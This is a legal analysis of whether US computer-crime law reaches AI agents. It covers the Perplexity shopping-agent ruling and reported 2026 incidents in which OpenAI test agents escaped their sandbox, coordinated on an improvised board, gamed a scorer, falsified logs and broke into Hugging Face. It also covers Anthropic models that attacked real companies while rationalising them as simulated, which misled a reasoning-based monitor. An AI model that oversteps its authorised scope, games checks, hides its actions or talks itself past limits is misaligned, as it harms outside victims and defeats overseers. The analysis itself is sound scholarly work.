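The panel also decided that the shopper, not Perplexity, was using the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those acts did not "by themselves" amount to entry. The judges left open the possibility that, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to gain entry.

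*Power Ventures* did not settle who accesses a computer when an agent acts, because the judges there assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and focused almost entirely on authorization. The panel did not find *BrandTotal* a good match either, because the Assistant does more than passively collect data.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to Amazon's civil claim because the words of the CFAA must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges worried that if Perplexity were violating the CFAA, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the violation. They doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

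This is a sound reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the user is the right person to name. If the user accesses Amazon, she is closer to a possible offence than an accomplice would be. Her defence has to be that she is authorized to use her own account, which the panel did not examine.

The panel's reasoning about California's computer crime law seems weaker. That law also forbids *causing* a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Instructions from Perplexity's servers lead fairly directly to input on Amazon's. The panel acknowledged that the definition might be broader than the federal one, but said the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and again named the user. It did not explain why the user and Perplexity could not both have caused it.

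Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would make shopping on its site worse. It also pointed to security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

The ruling concerns only what "access" means in these statutes, as applied to this product on the evidence so far, and the judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and Amazon could still present new evidence. The panel considered two statutes and one product, so Rijo (2026)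 goes too far in writing, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Wilson Sonsini says the federal law against circumventing digital locks remains available, as do claims such as interference with property or contracts.

### Reactions and the attempt at a rehearing

EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's reading, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct, since users operate the tool. McCarthy (2026) was also pleased, but noted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the panel had not overturned *Power Ventures* and that Perplexity might still face other claims.

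Goldman was less sure. In comments below McCarthy's post, he recalled a case about Cablevision, which stored customers' television recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But in a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers quickly buy concert tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software, while RMG did things like relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps only the brokers should have been liable.

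Goldman thinks the cases may be reconcilable if a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it helps its users enough, but nobody knows how much help is enough. Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant might count as such help. It did not affect the panel's analysis of access, although the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* had described the facts as "not especially favorable to Perplexity".

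Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges. It argued that the panel had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). It also objected that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). This objection is more technical but still matters because appeals courts are supposed to defer to a trial judge's view of the evidence on a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit denied the petition on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

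### An agent on the developer's own servers

Some developers run the agent's browser in a data centre instead of on the user's computer. If the kettle shopper used such an agent, the developer's own machine would log in to her Amazon account and request the pages. The panel could no longer say that the company never communicated with Amazon's servers.

The developer would then probably be accessing Amazon's computers, and a court would have to decide whether that access was authorized. *Power Ventures* is still good law on that question, so a letter from Amazon telling the developer to stop might be enough to make further access unauthorized. Intent would also be easier to prove, because a company that keeps a shopping service running after such a letter intends its machines to enter the site, even if it has no particular customer in mind.

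A court could try to extend the tool theory by treating the remote browser as the shopper's tool. Cablevision's customers similarly pressed a button at home while the company's equipment did the copying. But that was a copyright case, and the CFAA is about entry. The Cablevision ruling would be a poor guide for a developer because the Ninth Circuit's description of Power implied that Power had entered Facebook's servers.

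In both designs, the same model could receive the same request and buy the same kettle, with the developer's servers deciding where to click. It is a little odd, then, that whether the CFAA applies to the developer would depend on which computer sent the final request to Amazon. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* (Miller, 2026) argues that developers have a powerful incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. This design isn't obviously safer for users, since an agent in someone's everyday browser may be able to reach every account that person has left logged in.

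### An agent that does what its user forbade

Suppose instead that the shopper shares her computer with her brother, and that Comet has saved his Amazon password. She tells the Assistant to find the cheapest kettle but stay out of his account. The Assistant works out that he might get a members' discount, writes in its reasoning that his account is off limits, and logs in anyway. Neither Amazon nor the brother has agreed to this. This is a knowing scope violation, and the Assistant has also gone through a password gate.

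For ordinary shopping, the panel concluded that the user accesses the site with the Assistant's help. The shopper here could likewise be said to have accessed her brother's account, because she started the task and the login came from her computer, but she did not do so intentionally, since she had expressly ruled it out. The Assistant cannot have accessed the account, because it is a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, which the panel held is not in itself access. The account was therefore entered without any person intentionally accessing it.

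The tool theory produces this result because it makes sense to treat a tool's action as the user's only when the tool is doing what she asked. Perplexity's argument that the Assistant has no intent apart from the user's directions likewise fails when the Assistant acts against them. The same applies to the timber agent's login, with the research firm in the shopper's place. Morris's case is different because he wanted his worm to get into the computers.

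An agency test would not fill the gap on its own. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) argues that someone who borrows a password shares the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's agent. He compares the borrower to an employee given a key to his boss's house to feed the pets. The test suggests that a login the account holder has forbidden is unauthorized, which seems right. But it assumes that the borrower is a person who can be liable. Combined with the tool theory, it would establish that the access was unauthorized without identifying anyone who committed it.

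Amazon's best argument against Perplexity would be that the company controls the Assistant in a way that amounts to gaining entry, a question the panel left open. Smith had observed that the Assistant relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. When the user has forbidden the login, the direction to log in comes only from the servers, which makes Perplexity look more like the one using the tool. Amazon would still have to prove intent, but the instruction came from a model, and presumably nobody at Perplexity knew about the brother or his account. To find intent, a court would have to treat the model's output as the company's own state of mind, or find an employee who knew that the Assistant did this sort of thing and wanted it to continue.

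The law firm ZwillGen reads the ruling to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a protected computer. If so, the Assistant's note that the account was off limits cannot prove intent. The note could still be evidence in a negligence claim, which the panel left open, because that claim would not require proof that anyone intended the login. The brother could use the note to argue that the model had recognized the instruction and that Perplexity should have built the Assistant to stop at that point.

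## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The incident resembles the hypothetical case of the shopper whose Assistant logs in to her brother's account, but on a larger scale. OpenAI had trained the models, deployed the agents and set the task, so no outside customer could count as the person using the tool. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, but in their reasoning the agents repeatedly described Hugging Face as out of bounds.

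### The test and the break-in

Most of the public facts come from two accounts dated 26 August 2026, OpenAI's technical report and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in a real program and must use it to build a working attack. The agent proves the attack worked by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Agents were told to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most they could do.

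Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because a real flaw doesn't always give an attacker anything useful. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimated that a higher share, roughly 30 to 40%, were impossible. Almost all the trouble started with the 198 unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

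The tests started on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. They got out through flaws in that service and entered Hugging Face using login credentials they had found online and flaws they had discovered themselves. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

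On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the shared service, where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

The two accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the assigned flaw. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into Hugging Face.

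On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board. The attack began early the next morning, and that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

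Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

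### What the agents' reasoning shows

The agents crossed both a technical limit, the sandbox, and an instructed one, the rule about using only the assigned flaw. This counts as a knowing scope violation only if the agents recognized those limits, and their transcripts contain a lot of evidence that they did.

One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of the test.

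A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but continued with the rest of the attack. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). In a human defendant, this kind of selective restraint would be strong evidence that the person knew the systems belonged to someone else.

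No agent is known to have tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

The evidence from concealment is less clear. In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agents show an interest in altering the record, and about 7% contain falsified entries, all of them small tests. But the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This suggests they expected the scorer to reject their actions, which doesn't establish that they knew Hugging Face would object. Some agents also gave innocent-sounding descriptions to harmful material they submitted to Hugging Face, which a court may find more telling.

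About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. These figures measure participation and don't show how many agents knowingly exceeded their authorization. The finding that agents often recognized the act as unintended came from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time and from quotations from various runs. Nobody has published a count of how many attackers wrote, before joining, that Hugging Face was off limits.

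Some agents may also have thought they were following orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 25 as having an assignment from another agent. OpenAI had trained some of its models to collaborate, and one researcher there suggested that this might explain why agents accepted such assignments. Even if so, the assignments didn't authorize access to Hugging Face, because the agents that gave them had no right to grant it.

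The investigation had unusual strengths and serious limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They obtained the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

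Wijk and colleagues could not read that much text by hand, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They did not have access to the research model that had driven the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, and could redact anything that was not public. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting.

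Despite these problems, the main finding that the agents recognized the limits seems fairly secure, though the percentages are less so. OpenAI had good reason to present its models favourably, yet its own report also describes them as cheating and says they were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's investigators later reconstructed a series of earlier episodes. Their findings should be kept separate from what anyone at the company knew when the episodes happened.

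On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files it could not reach for a spreadsheet task. It tried to break through the package service to the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Some had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials, found exposed online, to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says this was unrelated to the July attack.

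Its report says that, around 26 May, an internal team observed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. It does not say that anyone saw the full extent of the activity that month.

The next, more specific warning came after agents running ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the following day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

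The agents' heavy traffic then knocked the service offline late on 4 July. Responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. They shut it down, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared password and blocked the flaw they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

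The 27 June decision did not lead directly to the attack on Hugging Face, though it looks bad in hindsight. That run belonged to an earlier round of testing, and OpenAI replaced the service and erased the old board before the next round. The decision to resume testing on 7 July seems more important. By then OpenAI had evidence that agents doing this same test would take over a service they were only supposed to download from. It had closed the hole they used, but the agents found another within about a day.

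The paper that introduced ExploitGym had also reported agents solving tasks by routes other than the assigned one, which made cheating foreseeable. But taking a forbidden route inside a test does not show that an agent will attack another company. The May and June episodes are better evidence of that risk, because agents left the test environment or took over part of the system around it.

OpenAI also found after the attack that training had contributed to the problem. Agents sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they should not have touched, and they did so more often as training went on. If managers had known this in early July, it would have been damaging evidence of their state of mind. According to the report, staff discovered it later.

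### Applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A human who had done what the agents did would have little defence. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers, and the intruder took private information from them. Nobody entitled to give permission had done so, and the agents used stolen credentials and software flaws to get past access controls, so *Van Buren* would not help. The response almost certainly cost more than $5,000. It is harder to find a person who satisfies the remaining elements.

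| Element | The agents | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI as a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person under the Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accessed Hugging Face's computers | In practice, but the law would look for someone behind the tool | Only through the agents | Probably |
| Intended that access | Their reasoning fits the description, without legal effect | No public evidence | Only if a court can attribute an intention to it |

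The agents do not meet the first step of the test, because the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity treats an agent as a tool. Their remarks about scope do not express the mental state of anyone the Act covers, however incriminating they look.

Among staff, the researchers who launched the tests are the obvious candidates for prosecution. They intended the agents to break into computers, but only practice targets set up for the tests. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular person meant the agents to enter a real company's systems, or perhaps was practically certain that they would. Even practical certainty might not be enough under a statute that uses the word "intentionally".

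The on-call staff of 27 June are weaker candidates. They knew that agents were misusing an internal service and let them continue, but they did not start the July runs, and the misuse they knew about was on OpenAI's own network, where OpenAI controls access. Somebody who watched the agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and left them running would be a stronger candidate, but nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anybody was watching.

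A court that follows the tool theory would probably conclude that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. Perplexity avoided a similar conclusion because its servers never communicated with Amazon's and a shopper was using the tool. OpenAI ran these agents on its own machines for its own purposes, so it can hardly name someone else as the user, even though the agents sent part of their traffic through another organization's system.

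A court would still have to find intent. American courts usually attribute to a company the intent of an employee who committed the offence while doing the company's work, and here there may be no such employee. Some courts also let a jury combine what different employees knew. This could matter for OpenAI, because one team had seen the forbidden internet access in May, the on-call staff saw the message board in June, and the responders saw the administrator takeover in July. Combined, this would mean the company knew that its agents cooperated, broke out and took control of systems. But that is knowledge of a risk, which does not amount to an intent to enter Hugging Face.

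A court could avoid the problem by treating the agents' reasoning as OpenAI's own. Gervais and Nay's theory roughly supports this approach, but it fits badly with a ruling that calls the agent a tool, because an owner's intentions don't normally come from a tool.

The same element is missing for the agents' other victims. On the way to Hugging Face, the agents took over someone's application on the cloud service Modal and used a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI does not name.

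### Recklessness and the crash test

Many people's first reaction is that OpenAI was reckless. They argue that it took a model trained to be persistent, removed the filters against hacking, told it to hack and left it connected to a service that could reach the outside world. Agents had already taken over that service once. Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" when he opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

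One could defend the evaluation by comparing it to a crash test. Carmakers deliberately crash cars to find out how dangerous they are before selling them, and people don't consider this reckless. OpenAI likewise turned off the filters to see what the models could do and design safeguards to match. A developer that tested only with the filters on might badly underestimate a model's capabilities and so put the public at risk.

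This is a good defence of turning the filters off, and I think courts should want developers to run such tests, but it is a much weaker defence of the sandbox. A crash-test engineer may drive as fast as he likes because the track is closed, but if a car had gone through the barrier two weeks earlier, people would ask what he had done to strengthen the barrier before the next run.

In its defense, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaw, and it says the agents escaped the second time through a previously unknown one. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) instead describes the service as misconfigured. That would be harder to excuse, because it would be OpenAI's own mistake rather than a defect nobody had discovered. But even on OpenAI's account, blocking one known flaw was a weak precaution, because the agents' job was to attack software and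 OpenAI was testing their ability to find unknown flaws, or something close to it.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that better precautions were available. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for its commercial coding agent, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings were made with hindsight, and OpenAI calls the first preliminary. But a claimant in an ordinary negligence case would use them, because they suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the harm with reasonable care and still run the test.

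Criminal recklessness also requires that a person was aware of a substantial risk to outsiders and consciously ignored it. One could argue this of whoever approved the restart on 7 July, depending on what that person had been told. Under the CFAA, recklessness would still not be enough, because even the reckless-damage offence requires intentional access. A court might therefore have to acquit even if it accepted the whole argument about the filters and the sandbox.

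### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which makes AI-assisted break-ins a priority for federal prosecutors, was a month old when the attack happened. Its typical target would be a criminal who tells an agent to steal a company's customer records. Existing law covers that person well because he intends the access and uses the agent as a tool, so the order mainly affects how much attention prosecutors give such cases.

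The order is much less useful when nobody asked for the intrusion. OpenAI arguably used AI to break into computers, because its researchers told the agents to hack, but they meant the practice targets, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that they intended the intrusion. Congress would have to create a new offence to cover developers that carelessly let their agents escape, similar to the one Mishcon de Reya has raised as a possibility for Britain.

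### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's announcement. Since then, most of the publicly known legal pressure has come from the states. Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, chose not to sue. A CFAA claim would have required it to prove the same missing intent, but it might have had a good negligence case.

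State attorneys general have relied on consumer protection laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken such a law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The letter said the company "may have violated State and federal law" and mentioned consumer protection and data privacy (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

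LASST, a nonprofit legal group, has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 30 September 2026). OpenAI says the case is without merit. LASST's claim is hard to dispute morally, but no American court has yet adopted it as a general rule, and liability under the CFAA would require much more.

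The largest case so far is California's, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, one against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances, which are harms to rights that a community shares. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the danger its models posed and still tested them with weak containment and too little supervision. It also accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

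This approach avoids most of the difficulties with the CFAA. California does not have to identify who accessed Hugging Face's computers or show that anyone meant to. It can focus on human decisions about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told people about them. The agents' reasoning still matters as evidence of what kind of system OpenAI was running.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court accepts those numbers, they are good evidence for the claim that OpenAI misled the public, and they make it harder to describe the July incident as a one-off. YAC News reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents, so much of the evidence about who knew what may not have come out yet.

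California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who relied on a false assurance, the total would be much larger. The required changes in practice could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, since they might determine how it is allowed to test its models.

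OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the published investigations and to new safeguards. His point about other labs may well be fair, but if the whole industry has identified the problem, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

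## Anthropic's evaluation incidents: what did the model know?

OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. In four incidents at Anthropic, models also broke into real companies' systems, but they mostly wrote that their targets were simulated or part of the exercise. If they believed that, they did not knowingly exceed their authorization. Anthropic accepted in July 2026 that the models had believed it, but largely withdrew that explanation in September after experiments on what they had believed.

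### The four incidents

Anthropic started checking its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that staff found within a day of starting to review 141,006 test runs. In August they found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

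All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, this time from a fictional organization's machines. According to its instructions, Claude (Anthropic's name for its models) had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. As in OpenAI's tests, the filters that normally block hacking were off.

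The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read in the exercise materials that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It spent much of the session trying to get the email address it needed to open an account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's live database.

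Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. When it failed, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the worst it downloaded user records and deleted an account. In another incident, the test environment automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting. The model then scanned neighbouring addresses, broke into a real company's system and stopped once it recognized whose system it was.

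The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

It is unclear whether any of the models disobeyed an instruction. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and "You do not have internet access" is a description, not a prohibition. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The limits the models did cross were those of outside companies that had never agreed to take part. Whether these were knowing scope violations therefore depends on whether the models recognized that the systems belonged to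 outsiders.

### Anthropic's two accounts

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they reached was simulated. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation poorly, because it had recognized that the company was real and continued anyway.

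By 31 August Anthropic suspected that the models had engaged in motivated reasoning by interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them keep going. In its full reassessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. In law, recklessness also requires that the person be aware of the risk.

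Anthropic changed its mind mainly because it had relied on the wrong kind of evidence, and it regretted making strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The two accounts are compatible on this point, because a company can fail to isolate a test properly and the model can also behave badly once it is online.

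### How to test what a model believed

Anthropic's researchers used four methods. They began by reading the chain of thought, despite its gaps.

They also questioned the models by cutting a transcript off at some point, adding a question such as whether the systems were real, and having the model answer. The answers varied with the wording of the question. A question may also introduce an idea into the model's text that was absent when it acted.

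Resampling is closer to an experiment. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue many times. If the model attacks as often when the evidence suggests a real target as when it suggests a fake one, its stated belief about the target probably did not drive the attack. However, an edited transcript may look unnatural, and it still contains the model's earlier harmful steps, which may encourage more of them.

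Finally, the researchers used interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. One tool describes that activity in a paragraph of ordinary language, but the description sometimes contains false details. Another measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word, so it produces only single words.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. For a question about what the model believed, resampling arguably deserves more weight, because it does not depend on the model's own account. Trusting that account was the mistake in July. AI graders classified most of the results for every method, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than absolute percentages.

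### Mythos 5 and wilful blindness

Mythos 5 nearly stopped early in the run. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, it noted signs that it was on the real internet. At the next step it wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then it convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems' calendars showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

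The model could interpret the evidence correctly. When researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Shortly after the model settled on the plan, up to 88% of its answers to questions acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but almost none did by the time it published the package. When it admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding.

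In a human, this would look a lot like wilful blindness. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), about a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This was a civil patent case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

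Neither condition clearly fits Mythos 5. When it acknowledged possible harm, it usually hedged with a figure like 10%, which does not amount to believing that harm was highly probable. The interpretability results may be evidence of a stronger belief. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, one tool's description of its internal activity indicated that the environment was real. This is the most direct evidence of a hidden belief, but Anthropic considers it inconclusive and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

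On deliberate avoidance, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Five times it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though never while it was considering a harmful action. The fryer company went further by withholding the crucial fact from the one person it had hired to find the problem.

Legal recklessness is a better match. When researchers gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted against outside systems in about 45% of runs, as often as before. In one run it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". A person who did that would be consciously disregarding a risk. But as with OpenAI's staff, recklessness about whether a break-in will happen does not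 satisfy the CFAA.

Strong evidence that the host was real had not changed the model's behaviour, but an explicit statement did. When researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

The comparison with a human is weakest on memory. A long run contains more text than a model can handle at once, so the software occasionally replaces the transcript with a summary. After the second summary, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged real-world impact jumped from near zero to about 40%. Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Wilful blindness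 assumes a fairly stable person who suspects something and then deliberately avoids confirming it, and it is unclear whether anything in the transcript was stable enough to do that.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as putting nobody at risk. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A judge who reads such a transcript could be misled in the same way. Courts already treat a defendant's self-serving explanations with caution, and a model's explanation probably calls for at least as much.

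### The research model and mistake of fact

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the circumstances. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a defence if it rules out the mental element that the offence requires. A hunter who kills a man he mistook for a deer has not knowingly killed a person, though he may have been reckless or negligent. If the offence requires knowledge, the mistake does not have to be reasonable.

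The research model fits this doctrine best because it tried to find out whether the internet was real. After losing its target, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) testing this. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and that the machines near its target had been set up for other competitors.

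This reasoning was also biased, though less severely than Mythos 5's. During the deliberation, the model counted 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time counted 66%. In replays of the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When researchers suggested to the model that its reasoning had been biased, it always at least partly agreed.

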